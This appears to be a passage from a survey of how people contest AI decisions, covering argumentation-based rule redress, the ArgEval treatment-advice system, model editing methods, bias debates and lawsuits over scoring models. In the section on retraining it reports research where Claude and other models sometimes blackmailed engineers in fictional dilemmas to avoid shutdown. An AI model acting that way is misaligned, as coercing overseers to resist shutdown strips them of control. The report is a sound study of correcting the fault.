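Incremental redress was faster than relearning in all 60 comparisons. On the mushroom data, it took 36 seconds in total, while relearning took almost an hour and a half. But the researchers did not specifically choose examples that the rules got wrong, so most of the additions were probably not contestations. Only 16 of the 60 made the incrementally learned rule set longer, and these were also the slow runs. The other 44 apparently fitted the existing rules, so the program only had to confirm this. In the 16 cases that required a change, incremental redress was about 4 to 48 times faster than relearning.

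The paper also proves that incremental redress is possible whenever redress from scratch is. The proof disables every old learned rule by attacking its assumption, then adds the rules that relearning would have produced. De Angelis and colleagues point out that nobody would do this in practice. Their algorithm kept most of the old rules in the experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

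The researchers did not measure accuracy or the effect of a redress on cases outside the examples. They warn that the two methods can produce rules with different stable extensions, so the choice of method might determine whether a third person gets a loan. On the congressional votes, one rule set had five more rules than the other after only ten additions.

The published figures suggest, discouragingly, that each exception may fit little more than the person who prompted it. For the autism data, the program learned about 385 rules from 635 examples, which suggests that many rules cover only a case or two. Of the ten examples added, all five positive ones required a new rule and none of the five negative ones did. The existing rules had apparently missed all five positive cases, and none of the first four corrections helped with the next one, though five cases are too few to settle whether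 exceptions are generally this narrow.

### Why two papers classify the method differently

De Angelis and colleagues write that they deal only with contested outputs, the first of the three settings that Leofante and colleagues distinguish, and leave contested rules to future work. Dejl and colleagues nevertheless describe the same method as a form of global contestability, because people contest a learned model. Toni co-wrote both the De Angelis and Dejl papers.

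The two descriptions are compatible because one concerns the target and the other the reach. Jo disputes only her own refusal, but the redress changes a rule that the bank applies to everyone, so it can help people who never complained. If the program can only make an exception for Jo by name, the target is the same but the redress reaches only her case.

It is unclear whether the method is globally contestable in Dejl and colleagues' sense, which requires the revised mechanism to do better on other cases. De Angelis and colleagues checked only that it still fits the old examples. A regulator who objects to the break rule itself cannot use the method directly. She would have to find an applicant whom the rule treats badly, or invent one as ARES does, and hope that the program learns the right exception from that case.

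## ArgEval: one contested case that changes later recommendations

ArgEval lets people edit shared arguments directly, so they don't have to find a suitable applicant and hope that a program learns the right exception from her case. Dejl and colleagues released it in March 2026 and tested it on treatment advice for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Like an ArgLLM, it uses a language model to write and score arguments. An ArgLLM writes new arguments for every case, but ArgEval writes them once for each treatment, so a correction prompted by one patient remains in place for the next.

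### From guidelines to general arguments

ArgEval starts from documents that explain how to make a certain kind of decision, in this case four clinical guidelines. A language model prepares the system in four steps:

1. **List the options.** The model reads the guidelines in short passages. It records each treatment, the broader category it belongs to and the passages that mention it.
2. **Write the arguments.** For each treatment, the model reads those passages and writes arguments for and against it. Each argument comes with a condition, in plain words, that describes the patients it applies to.
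3. **Score the arguments.** The model gives each argument a base score. The claim that the treatment is suitable is the root of the tree, and it gets either a neutral 0.5 or a score from the model.
4. **Formalise the conditions.** The model translates each condition into a form that a program can check, such as "age is at least 65". Every fact that a condition uses goes on a shared list of parameters, with a definition.

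This produces a *general QBAF* for each treatment, which covers all patients. In some versions of the system, the model also gets an argument template that the researchers developed with a medical expert. The template addresses whether the patient has any contraindications, whether the guidelines show a net benefit, and whether an incompatible alternative would be better.

The model found 179 treatments in the guidelines. Dejl and colleagues kept nine. They left out combinations and any treatment that fewer than three of the four guidelines mention. An oncologist confirmed that the nine include the most common single treatments. The test therefore covers whether each treatment suits a patient, but not how to combine treatments into a plan.

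### Fitting the arguments to a patient

A language model reads a description of each new patient and fills in the parameters. A program then removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, along with any arguments beneath it. DF-QuAD computes the treatment's score from the remaining arguments.

The paper's example is an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. He scores 90 on the Karnofsky Performance Status (KPS), a scale from 0 to 100 for how well a patient manages daily life. The table shows the general QBAF for surgery. "Eloquent" structures are parts of the brain that control functions such as movement or speech.

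| Argument | Type | Base score | Condition | Applies to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients live longer after complete removal of the tumour | support | 0.80 | grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible, KPS 70 to 100 | no |
| Surgery is the standard first treatment | support | 0.80 | grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible | no |
| Surgeons should take a biopsy instead if the location makes removal unsafe | attack | 0.88 | eloquent structure involved, or KPS below 50 | yes |
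| Trials in elderly patients have not shown that removal extends survival | attack | 0.70 | grade 4 tumour, age 65 or over | yes |

Surgeons cannot safely remove the tumour, so neither supporting argument applies. The pooled attack is 1 − 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.964, so surgery scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964, or about 0.02.

The same four arguments produce different scores for other patients. For a fit 60-year-old whose tumour is safely removable and involves no eloquent structure, only the two supporting arguments apply, and surgery scores 0.98. For an otherwise identical 75-year-old, the argument about elderly patients also applies, and the score is 0.63. The conditions limit when each argument applies, as the learned exceptions did for the loan rules.

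### What a user can contest

A user can contest four parts of the system. The table gives an example of each and shows who else the change affects.

| Part | Example of a contestation | Other patients affected |
|---|---|---|
| The list of options | Adding a treatment that the model missed | All later patients, once the treatment has its own general QBAF |
| A general QBAF | Lowering an argument's base score or adding an argument | Later patients who meet the argument's condition |
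| A parameter's definition | Stating that a tumour in the thalamus rules out safe removal | Later patients whose details the model extracts differently as a result |
| One patient's extracted parameters | Changing "safe removal possible" from yes to no | None |

Only the first three changes persist, so the same mistake can be corrected locally or globally. If the model wrongly records that surgeons can remove a man's thalamic tumour, his doctor can correct his record, which fixes the advice only for him. If she clarifies the definition, the model should also record the next such patient's tumour correctly.

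The local correction is sometimes better. A surgeon who studies a scan might conclude that one patient's thalamic tumour is removable after all. She should then change that patient's record rather than the definition, because a new definition would apply her judgment to people whose scans she has not seen.

A hospital committee could also read a general QBAF and edit it without any patient in mind.

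### Performance before any correction

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 synthetic patients. The patients covered every combination of four ages, three results for a genetic marker called MGMT, five KPS values, three tumour locations and two sexes, and a language model turned each combination into a short description. An algorithm labelled each of the nine treatments "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" for each patient, using rules that an oncologist had helped write and had reviewed. This gave 3,240 labels. Sex should not affect treatment, so the 360 descriptions cover only 180 medically distinct patients.

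They measured performance in two ways:

- **Label match** is the share of scores that fall in the right range: 0.5 to 1 for "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended".
- **Ranking quality** compares the order of the nine treatments with the ideal order and gives more weight to the top places. Its technical name is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), and a perfect ranking scores 1.

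The ranges for label match overlap on purpose, to reflect uncertainty in medicine. But all three include 0.5, so a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would get a perfect label match without offering any advice. ArgEval with a neutral root gives a treatment 0.5 whenever no argument applies, which can raise its label match. Ranking quality is a useful check because it depends on putting the suitable treatments first.

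The researchers compared ArgEval with two other methods, using two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. In the first method, the language model alone was given the relevant guideline passages and the patient's description, and it scored each treatment. The second, ArgLLMs-O, adapts the method of Freedman and colleagues to a list of options and builds a new graph for every patient and treatment. The table gives the range across the versions of each method.

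| Method | Label match, gpt-oss / Qwen3 | Ranking quality, gpt-oss / Qwen3 | Output tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 5.4–6.6 |
| ArgLLMs-O | 0.84–0.87 / 0.82–0.86 | 0.96–0.97 / 0.97–0.98 | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval, neutral root | 0.69–0.85 / 0.79–0.88 | 0.85–0.97 / 0.94–0.98 | 0.6–2.0 |
| ArgEval, estimated root | 0.44–0.69 / 0.63–0.77 | 0.90–0.95 / 0.90–0.91 | 0.6–2.3 |

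ArgEval takes much less computation to run than the other methods. Once it has built the general QBAFs, it needs a language model only to extract each patient's parameters, while the other methods reason about all nine treatments for every patient. Even the version of ArgEval that produced the most output tokens (the units of text that a model writes) produced less than half as many as the plain model did in its shortest run. These counts exclude the tokens used to list the treatments, a step that all the methods shared.

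Its quality varied far more, with label match ranging from 0.4432 to 0.8818 across the 16 versions, and only two of them beat the plain model they were built on. A flaw in a general QBAF, like a correction to it, affects every patient the QBAF applies to, whereas a flaw in one ArgLLMs-O graph affects one treatment for one patient.

A neutral root gave a better label match in all eight direct comparisons and a better ranking in six. This reverses the pattern in ArgLLMs, where the model's own rating of a claim usually helped. An ArgLLM rates the specific claim it has to judge, but ArgEval rates a treatment before it receives any information about the patient. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high starting score may still be wrong for many people.

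The other settings are harder to choose. With a neutral root and no template, a second layer of arguments raised label match from 0.69 to 0.85 for gpt-oss-20b but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.79 for Qwen3-30B. With the template, both effects reversed. The paper gives one result per version, and the models' output was partly random, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A hospital without labelled cases would have no good way to tell whether it had built one of the better versions.

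### Two corrections prompted by one patient

For the contestation study, Dejl and colleagues chose a version with moderate performance. It used gpt-oss-20b, one layer of arguments, a neutral root and the template. They contested its advice for the 85-year-old man described above. Two treatments were suitable for him: a short course of radiotherapy totalling 40 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) and the chemotherapy drug temozolomide.

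| Treatment | Suitable | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy, 40 Gy | yes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Radiotherapy, 60 Gy | no | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Surgery | no | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Temozolomide | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The other five treatments scored below 0.5 both times. At first, seven of the nine scores matched their labels, and temozolomide ranked fourth, behind two unsuitable treatments. In the ranking measure, a suitable treatment in place i counts for 1 / log₂(i + 1). The two suitable treatments ranked first and fourth, which gives 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The ideal ranking puts them first and second, which gives 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. Dividing 1.43 by 1.63 gives 0.877, the value the paper reports for this patient.

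The surgery error came from parameter extraction. The general QBAF contained the right objections to surgery, but the language model did not infer that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers clarified two definitions to specify that safe removal is impossible if the tumour infiltrates deep midline structures such as the thalamus, and that the thalamus counts as an eloquent or critical structure. With these definitions, the model extracted the right values and the score for surgery fell to 0.02.

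The 60 Gy error came from the weights. Four arguments supported this longer course for patients in good general condition, and two attacked it on the ground that elderly patients usually do better with 40 Gy. The researchers lowered the supporters from 0.93, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.87 to 0.75 each, and raised the attackers from 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.97 and 0.90. The published scores are enough to recalculate the result:

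- **Before:** the pooled support is 0.9999 and the pooled attack is 0.97, so the treatment scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0299 = 0.515.
- **After:** the pooled support is 0.9961 and the pooled attack is 0.997, so the treatment scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.0009 = 0.4995.

Six changes to the weights therefore moved the score by about 0.015. This was enough to put 60 Gy just below temozolomide and just inside the range for "not recommended", so the patient's result was perfect on both measures. A doctor would see both treatments at 0.50 on screen. The score barely moved because pooling several strong arguments on each side brings both totals close to 1, which leaves the treatment near its starting score.

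The new definitions are also much better justified than the new weights, because they state a medical fact that another doctor can check. The researchers adjusted the weights until the score dropped below 0.5, and nothing in the guidelines supports scoring an argument about elderly patients at 0.97 rather than 0.85.

Changing a condition might have worked better. If the four supporting arguments had applied only below a certain age, they would have dropped out for this man and left 60 Gy with a score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.97, or about 0.02. Patients below the age limit would have kept the same scores. The paper does not test this kind of edit, although the conditions are part of the general QBAF.

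### What happened to everyone else

The researchers then ran the corrected system on all 360 patients. Label match rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784 and ranking quality from 0.9654 to 0.9775. Both figures are higher than those of any other method that used gpt-oss-20b. Converting label match into numbers of labels gives the following:

| System, with gpt-oss-20b | Labels matched, out of 3,240 | Labels missed |
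|---|---|---|
| ArgEval before the corrections | 2,595 | 645 |
| ArgEval after the corrections | 2,846 | 394 |
| Plain language model | 2,843 | 397 |

The corrections added 251 matches, only two of them for the man whose case prompted the corrections. On this measure, ArgEval meets the definition of global contestability, since a challenge raised on one case improved the results for others. The corrected version matched three more labels than the plain model, but 11 fewer than the best uncorrected version of ArgEval, which used Qwen3-30B. Its lead over the plain model in ranking quality is clearer, at 0.9775 to 0.9578.

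The 251 is a net figure, and the paper does not report how many labels went from right to wrong. The corrections might have fixed 251 labels and made none wrong, or fixed 300 and made 49 wrong. In principle, the totals allow for as many as 394 labels made wrong.

The correction can make some patients' recommendations worse because the new 60 Gy weights apply to everyone who meets the conditions. The risk is not to patients to whom only the four supporting arguments apply, since their score for the treatment falls only from 0.99996 to 0.998. But suppose the two strongest supporting arguments and the attacking argument weighted at 0.85 apply to another patient. Her score for 60 Gy falls from 0.57 to 0.48. If the oncologist's rules recommend the treatment for her, the correction has made her advice worse.

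The paper also reports only the combined effect of the two corrections, so the clearer definitions may account for most of the gain. A third of the test patients had tumours in the thalamus, and the system may have made the same mistake about surgery for all of them. A correction that names the thalamus would help less in a hospital where such tumours are rarer.

Other choices in the study also favoured a large gain. A version with a moderate score had more errors to correct than the best version. The labels came from rules, so one edit that brought ArgEval closer to a rule could fix dozens of labels at once. Real oncologists might disagree about some of these patients, and a correction that satisfied one could look like an error to another.

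The comparison with the plain model is also uneven, because only ArgEval received human corrections. Somebody could have added the same sentences about the thalamus to the plain model's instructions, where they would also have stayed for every later patient. ArgEval would still have the advantage that people can trace how a change affects the score. But the experiment does not show that ArgEval uses a correction better than a plain model would.

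### The facts still come from a language model

ArgEval's explanation is faithful only from the extracted parameters onwards, so the graph doesn't show why the model classified safe removal as possible. One of the two errors in the study occurred at this step. The test descriptions were also unusually easy to read because each was a short text written from a few known values, whereas hospital records are longer and often leave things out.

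A medical system with a similar division of labour shows how much the extracted facts matter. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model read lung cancer records while fixed rules chose the applicable part of the guideline. With carefully structured inputs, the rules' choice agreed with the doctors' plans in 67.0% of cases. The researchers then kept the same rules but removed the steps that prepared the inputs, one by one. Agreement fell to 65.3%, then 54.5%, and then 24.7% when the inputs were a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the cancer's stage.

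Lu and colleagues also found that fixed rules are useful when the inputs are good. Given identical patient details, the rules agreed with the doctors' plans in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the best of several ways of prompting a model to choose. These figures come from a small, older model. The models in the ArgEval study were also small, and a stronger one might recognise without help that surgeons cannot safely remove most thalamic tumours.

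Missing facts are another risk. Dejl and colleagues print one condition in full, for the argument that surgeons should take a biopsy instead. It is written in JSON Schema, a standard format for checking data. The condition lists the permitted values of a parameter but does not require the parameter to be present, so under the standard it counts as met when the parameter is missing. Unless the program handles missing values separately, an argument against surgery could apply to a patient because nobody recorded where the tumour was.

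### A stronger test

The contested patient was one of the 360 used to measure the improvement, and the people who corrected the advice for him knew the right answer. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) describes a related danger in systems that learn from both data and people. If the system shows users its training data and then treats their feedback as independent evidence, it counts the same information twice and may do worse on new cases. A better test would evaluate the corrections on patients the contesters had never seen.

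The held-out patients should have tumours in places not found among the 360. Holding out some of the 360 would not be enough, because each closely resembles several others. Ideally, the patient descriptions would come from real records, and several oncologists would label them independently. Testing on these patients would show whether the model can apply the new definition to a deep structure that the definition does not name.

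The contesters should be several doctors who did not design the system. Their corrections may be worse than the two in the paper. Wu, Weld and Heer, in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, combined experiments on people with simulations to study what happens when users choose which features a text classifier relies on. On average, the users' changes did not improve the classifier, and overfitting could make it worse on new texts. The classifier judged sentiment, so the result may not carry over to doctors editing medical arguments, but it is a good reason not to assume that a correction that fixes one case will help with others.

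Tests of ArgEval should include some deliberately mistaken contestations. A researcher could ask a doctor to argue against advice that was already right, or add a false sentence to a definition, then count how many patients get worse advice and check whether a reviewer notices the mistake. A definition that wrongly ruled out surgery for frontal lobe tumours could affect a third of the test patients.

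Corrected answers and new errors should be counted separately. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedGuideX* for a medical language model they had trained on guidelines. On one set of diagnostic cases, the training corrected 133 answers and made 55 right answers wrong. On a set of exam questions, it corrected 110 and made 22 wrong. The net gains are similar (78 and 88), but the first set has more than twice as many new errors. In medicine, the new errors might matter more than the net gain, because doctors may have come to trust the advice that used to be right.

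Shen and colleagues also tested whether the model changed its advice when it should. They took 100 cases based on guidelines kept out of training and made two edited copies of each, one in which the recommended action should change and one in which it should stay the same. The trained model got both the original and the edited case right in 51 of the 100 pairs where the action should change and 59 of the 100 where it should not. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the cases and the answers, so doctors would have to check them before anyone relied on the exact figures.

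The same design would suit ArgEval. Changing the location of the man's tumour from the thalamus to the frontal lobe should change the advice about surgery, but changing his sex should not. A test could run pairs of cases like these before and after each correction. It should also repeat the extraction several times without correction, because the model's output varies, so some labels will change by chance.

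A system in daily use would also collect far more than two corrections. In *ripple-down rules*, an older method, experts add rules to a program while they use it. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2005) reports that one pathology laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, or roughly 550 a month, while the program interpreted six million cases. At anything like this rate, later corrections to ArgEval would sometimes undo earlier ones, so a test should apply many corrections in sequence and keep checking that patients who already got the right advice still do.

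ArgEval could make some of this checking routine. Unlike De Angelis and colleagues' program, it does not test edits against past decisions. But changing a base score does not require running the language model again, so a hospital could recalculate the advice for all its stored cases with very little computation. A reviewer could then see every recommendation that would change before deciding whether to accept the edit. If a definition changed, the hospital would first have to run the language model on the stored cases again.

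## Contesting what a neural network has learned

A hospital committee can read ArgEval's arguments about surgery and edit one of them without referring to a particular patient's case. A neural network has no such arguments to read because it stores what it learned in training as numerical weights. Contesting the whole model (setting C in the loan example) therefore requires a readable account of what it learned, and then a way to change the weights to match the correction.

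### Switching off features

An early system for doing both dates from 2020. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people switch off parts of a text classifier. Their classifiers were small networks that turn a text into 30 numbers, called features, and weigh those features to choose a class. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program finds the phrases in the training texts that activate each feature most, and shows them as a word cloud.
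2. Ten crowd workers say which class the word cloud fits, or that it could be either.
3. If the majority disagrees with how the classifier uses the feature, the program disables the feature by multiplying its outgoing weights by zero.
4. The program retrains the last layer on the original data, with the disabled features still off.

The table shows the main results, averaged over three models per task. Macro F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that counts both classes equally. The bias scores measure how far error rates for texts about women and men differ from the overall rate, so lower is better.

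| Task | Features disabled, out of 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, from a short biography | 11.3 | Bias in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149 |
| Abusive or harmless text | 12 | Gender bias rose on both test sets |
| Christianity or atheism | 14.3 | Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts like the training data, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages |

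The religion classifier had learned to recognise atheist posts partly by their writers' names, such as Keith and Gregg. Those names did not help on other websites, so removing them slightly reduced accuracy on the original data but increased it by more on those sites.

The abuse classifier shows how a sensible-looking correction can backfire. Some of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these features because they did indicate abuse. The researchers then had one annotator disable every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This time, bias fell on three of the four measures and stayed about the same on the fourth, while macro F1 fell by 4% and 1%. But the researchers adopted this stricter rule after seeing the workers' choices fail, and they tested it on the same data.

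Leofante and colleagues cite FIND as an example of contesting a full model. FIND would be hard to apply to a large model because workers have to judge each feature. With ten workers per feature, a model with 30 features requires 300 answers. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 768 features before its last layer and would require 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling larger components in such models instead.

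### Cutting links from a causal graph

Russo and Toni (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, replaced the word clouds with a graph of causes and effects. Their network learns to predict every variable in a dataset from the others, including the one that the user cares about. The strength of the link from variable i to variable k is

w = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₕ²)

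where θ₁ to θₕ are the weights that carry i into the part of the network that predicts k. If age enters the part that predicts income through two weights, 0.3 and −0.4, the link has a strength of 0.5. The program draws an arrow from age to income if this strength is above a threshold and greater than the strength in the opposite direction. Training also penalises circular chains of influence, which is part of the reason for reading the arrows as causes.

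An expert looks at the graph and either changes the threshold or deletes arrows. The program sets the weights behind each deleted arrow to zero, retrains the rest and shows the new graph. This continues until the expert has no more objections.

In the main case study, the network used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The scores below are the probability that the network gives a higher ranking to a random person who earned more than $50,000 than to a random person who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

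| Version of the network | Links | Score, 1,000 training examples | Score, 20,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 210 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Common-sense constraints only | 116 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Threshold chosen automatically | 46 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Same threshold, then contested | 30 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The 46-link graph showed income as a cause of a person's sex and age. The researchers, acting as the experts, deleted the arrows into sex, age, race and native country. The contested network was smaller and made more sense, but it scored the same as before at all seven sample sizes, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from the automatic threshold.

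This is to be expected from the design. An arrow into "sex" belongs to the part of the network that predicts sex, so deleting it can affect income predictions only indirectly, through the layers that all the parts share. Contesting the arrow removed an absurd claim from the graph, but the income predictions hardly depended on that claim.

A lender's customer would more likely object to the arrow from sex to income. An expert can delete that arrow too, but a causally correct graph might include it, since discrimination does affect what women earn. Deleting it removes only the direct link, and the network could still infer sex because the same census data record whether someone is a husband or a wife.

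Cutting links can also make a network's predictions less accurate. On the largest sample of Californian house prices, using the automatic threshold raised the mean squared error from 0.66 to 1.02. Russo and Toni left tests with real experts to future work.

Neither system corrects a model by argumentation. FIND counts votes, and Russo and Toni's program accepts any deletion of an arrow without weighing reasons for or against it. The later *Argumentative Causal Discovery* (Russo, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) uses assumption-based argumentation to learn causal graphs from data, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) adds language models to an approach of this kind. If someone injected such a graph into a network, argumentation would determine which direct links the network may use.

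### Editing a copy of the network

The QBAF that corresponds to a multi-layer perceptron is as large as the network, and people can't make sense of thousands of arguments named after neurons. *SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) groups neurons in the same layer that have similar activations, merges each group into one neuron by averaging, and translates the smaller network into a QBAF. A global version of the graph describes the network's behaviour in general, and a local version describes how it handles one input.

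The smaller graph can reproduce the network's outputs while misrepresenting how the network computes them. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues illustrate SpArX with a network that identifies species of iris from four measurements. Merging turns its five hidden neurons into two arguments, and the outputs for one flower hardly change. But the argument that replaces the last hidden layer has a strength of only 0.0001, even though one of the three neurons it replaces was fully active and had a connection of weight 11.91 to the species *virginica*. Anyone contesting that result would have no reason to examine this argument. The example is extreme because each hidden layer shrinks to a single argument. *ILLC* (2025) proposes compressing the network layer by layer to make SpArX's graphs more faithful to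 its structure.

Peacock and colleagues also measured how well compression preserves the ranking of neurons and connections by influence. The ranking of neurons survived fairly well, with correlations above 0.7 throughout, but the ranking of connections did not. Only 23% to 62% of the ten most influential connections stayed in the top ten, depending on the dataset and the degree of compression. The graph is therefore more reliable for identifying which neurons matter than for choosing which attack or support to contest.

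SpArX describes a neural network as a graph but has no step that alters the network. Even a well-chosen edit to the graph, such as weakening an attack, leaves the network making the same decisions until someone translates the edit into a change to the network.

Peacock and colleagues used Yin and colleagues' algorithm to find edge weights that gave the small graph a desired output, then divided each weight equally among the connections that SpArX had merged. With these weights, the full network moved closer to the desired output in 80% to 99.5% of cases but reached it in only 2% to 21%. The paper does not report how often the prediction itself changed, which a person contesting it would want to know.

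Peacock and colleagues suspect that dividing the weights equally was a mistake, and a small calculation supports them. Suppose an input of 0.8 reaches a merged argument through an edge of weight 0.5, so that the argument receives 0.40. If the argument stands for two neurons, the rule gives each a connection of weight 0.25, so each receives 0.20, half of what it needs to behave like the argument. Splitting is right only for the connections that leave the two neurons, because their contributions add up.

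The larger problem, which a better rule would not fix, is that the algorithm looks for weights between 0 and 1 and starts from random ones instead of those the network learned. In the iris example, it replaced a weight of 12.63 with 0.57. Such a change may produce the desired output for one flower, but it would probably ruin the network's predictions for other flowers, which the experiment did not measure.

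The translated weights were a useful starting point for running the algorithm on the full network. At the highest compression, they cut the average search time by 43% to 87% for networks with at least 500 connections.

### Arguing over whether a model is biased

Some faults can be detected without inspecting the network's internals. In *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection*, Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025) build a debate about bias from a model's decisions alone. The debate starts with one person and her neighbourhood, the people most similar to her, and uses the success rates of two groups within that neighbourhood as evidence.

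Suppose the woman who took parental leave suspects that the bank's model treats parents unfairly. Of the 50 applicants most like her, 25 took parental leave, and the model approved 5 of them (20%). It approved 20 of the other 25 (80%). These rates become the base scores of two arguments. The argument scored 0.80 supports the claim that parents are at a disadvantage, and the one scored 0.20 attacks it. The claim itself starts at 0 because the method assumes a model is fair until there is evidence against it. With DF-QuAD, the claim's final strength is the difference between the two rates, 0.60.

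The other side can object to the choice of neighbourhood by asking three critical questions:

- Does it contain enough people?
- Does it include everyone who lies between two of its members, or has somebody picked the cases?
- Does it contain a reasonable mix of both groups?

A bad answer becomes an attack on the claim. If 30 people count as enough in the debate, a neighbourhood of ten produces an attack of (30 − 10) / 30 = 0.67. With the same approval rates of 20% and 80%, the pooled attack is 1 − 0.80 × 0.33 = 0.73, and the strength of the claim drops from 0.60 to 0.07.

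A further claim, that the model is biased against parents, combines the results from several neighbourhoods. The experiments used the 50, 100 and 200 people nearest to the same person. Each larger group contains the smaller ones, so combining them counts some evidence repeatedly. If each neighbourhood shows a gap of 0.30, pooling gives 1 − 0.70³ = 0.66, as if three independent groups had confirmed the disadvantage.

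The verdict is about a group, but only in the region around one person. It does not establish that the model decided her case wrongly, since she might be one of the parents it should refuse. It also does not cover the whole model, even though the paper calls the combined graph "global". To describe a whole model, Ayoobi and colleagues repeated the debate for 1,000 people and counted the verdicts.

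The first tests used models with deliberately built-in biases, including one that rejected all black women. The method identified this bias with 96% accuracy using 50 neighbours and 100% using 100 or more, while an earlier argumentative method, which examines one feature at a time, missed it completely. The next test used a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that American defendants will reoffend. The debates found bias against African-Americans in 77 cases and against white people in one. When GPT-4o made the predictions, the numbers were 129 and two. Nobody knows the true biases of these last two models, and the counts can't be compared as if they were rates, because the groups differ in size.

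A gap in success rates can also have an innocent explanation. The neighbours might differ in some way that matters for repayment, and the choice of distance measure determines who counts as a neighbour. Someone could raise these points as arguments, but the published scheme includes only the three critical questions. Debates between people and the system are still a proposal and have not been tested in a user study.

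Even if parents win the debate, the result does not identify which weights cause the bias. Because the method does not examine how the model reaches its decisions, it works for any classifier but does not show where to begin a repair.

### Retraining as redress

The bank could respond by training the model further, which Leofante and colleagues accept as redress. Further training doesn't require a readable graph, so it also works for large models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried it on a serious fault in Claude, Anthropic's language model. In fictional dilemmas, Claude and models from other companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

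On one such test, the original model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Training it on good responses to similar dilemmas reduced this to 15%, and training it on the same responses with the ethical reasoning written out reduced it to 3%. Three million tokens of less similar data, in which the model advises users who face ethical dilemmas, worked as well as 85 million tokens of data resembling the test.

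However, training on cases like those in the test improved the model's results on that test but not in separate audits of its behaviour. This exposes a weakness in Dejl and colleagues' definition of global contestability, which depends on whether a revised model does better on other cases from the same distribution. Training on similar dilemmas can meet this definition because the model improves on further dilemmas of the same kind. But if the complaint was that the model behaves badly under pressure, the training has corrected the fault only in the kind of dilemma where it was found.

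The benefit of written reasoning suggests that a model may learn more from the reasons for an objection than from the corrected answer alone. But the comparison covers only one fault and one test, and it doesn't show that the model now uses the reasoning it learned to write when it makes decisions. The company's own researchers also found the fault and chose the remedy, and no outsider made an argument that anyone had to answer, so the process was not contestation in the full sense.

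The effects of retraining may not last, either. In another project, Anthropic had AI agents propose training fixes for ten alignment failures. It acknowledges that its automated audits only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive training on other tasks. By contrast, a feature that FIND disables stays off as long as the program keeps multiplying the feature's weights by zero. But this guarantee covers only that feature, not the behaviour of the whole model, and the abuse classifier became more biased with 12 of its features off.

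However the bank changes its model, it would need to check the behaviour that people complained about. It could repeat the debate about parental leave with applicants who were not part of the first one. It should also run debates about other groups, because a change that raises approvals for parents could lower them for others.

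## Two court disputes: teacher scores in Houston and care denials at UnitedHealth

In two American lawsuits, people challenged statistical models, and the organizations using those models fought the claims. Houston's school district scored its teachers with a model that neither the teachers nor the district could inspect, and it settled with the teachers' union in 2017. Patients have been suing the health insurer UnitedHealth since 2023 over a tool that predicts how long they will need nursing care.

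### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which belongs to the software company SAS. A value-added model tries to measure how much a teacher adds to her students' learning. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith described the scoring in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). In outline, it works like this:

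1. The software compares the average growth in her students' test scores with the statewide average for that grade or course. This gives her EVAAS score.
2. It divides the score by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the score is.
3. The result puts her in one of five ratings. Between −1 and 1, she has "no detectable difference" from the average. Below −2, she is "well below" it.

If her students grew by 3 points less than average and the standard error is 1.2, her result is −2.5 and she is rated "well below". If the standard error were 2, her result would be −1.5, which is rated only "below".

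For most of this period, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012, the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers, defined as those scoring −2 or lower. Over the next few years, 20% to 25% of them left each year.

### What a teacher could check

A teacher received a general description of the method, instructions for reading her report, and a list of the students linked to her, with the share of each student's instruction she was responsible for. She might notice a student on the list whom she had never taught, but she had no way to detect a wrong test score at another school or a fault in the software.

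The district could not find such errors either. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and the district neither audited the scores nor hired anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert witness had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still could not reproduce the scores. SAS was therefore the only party able to find most mistakes.

The union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). The US Constitution requires due process before a public employer takes away a job that a contract protects. In Texas, this includes telling a teacher why she is losing her job in enough detail that she can point out any error.

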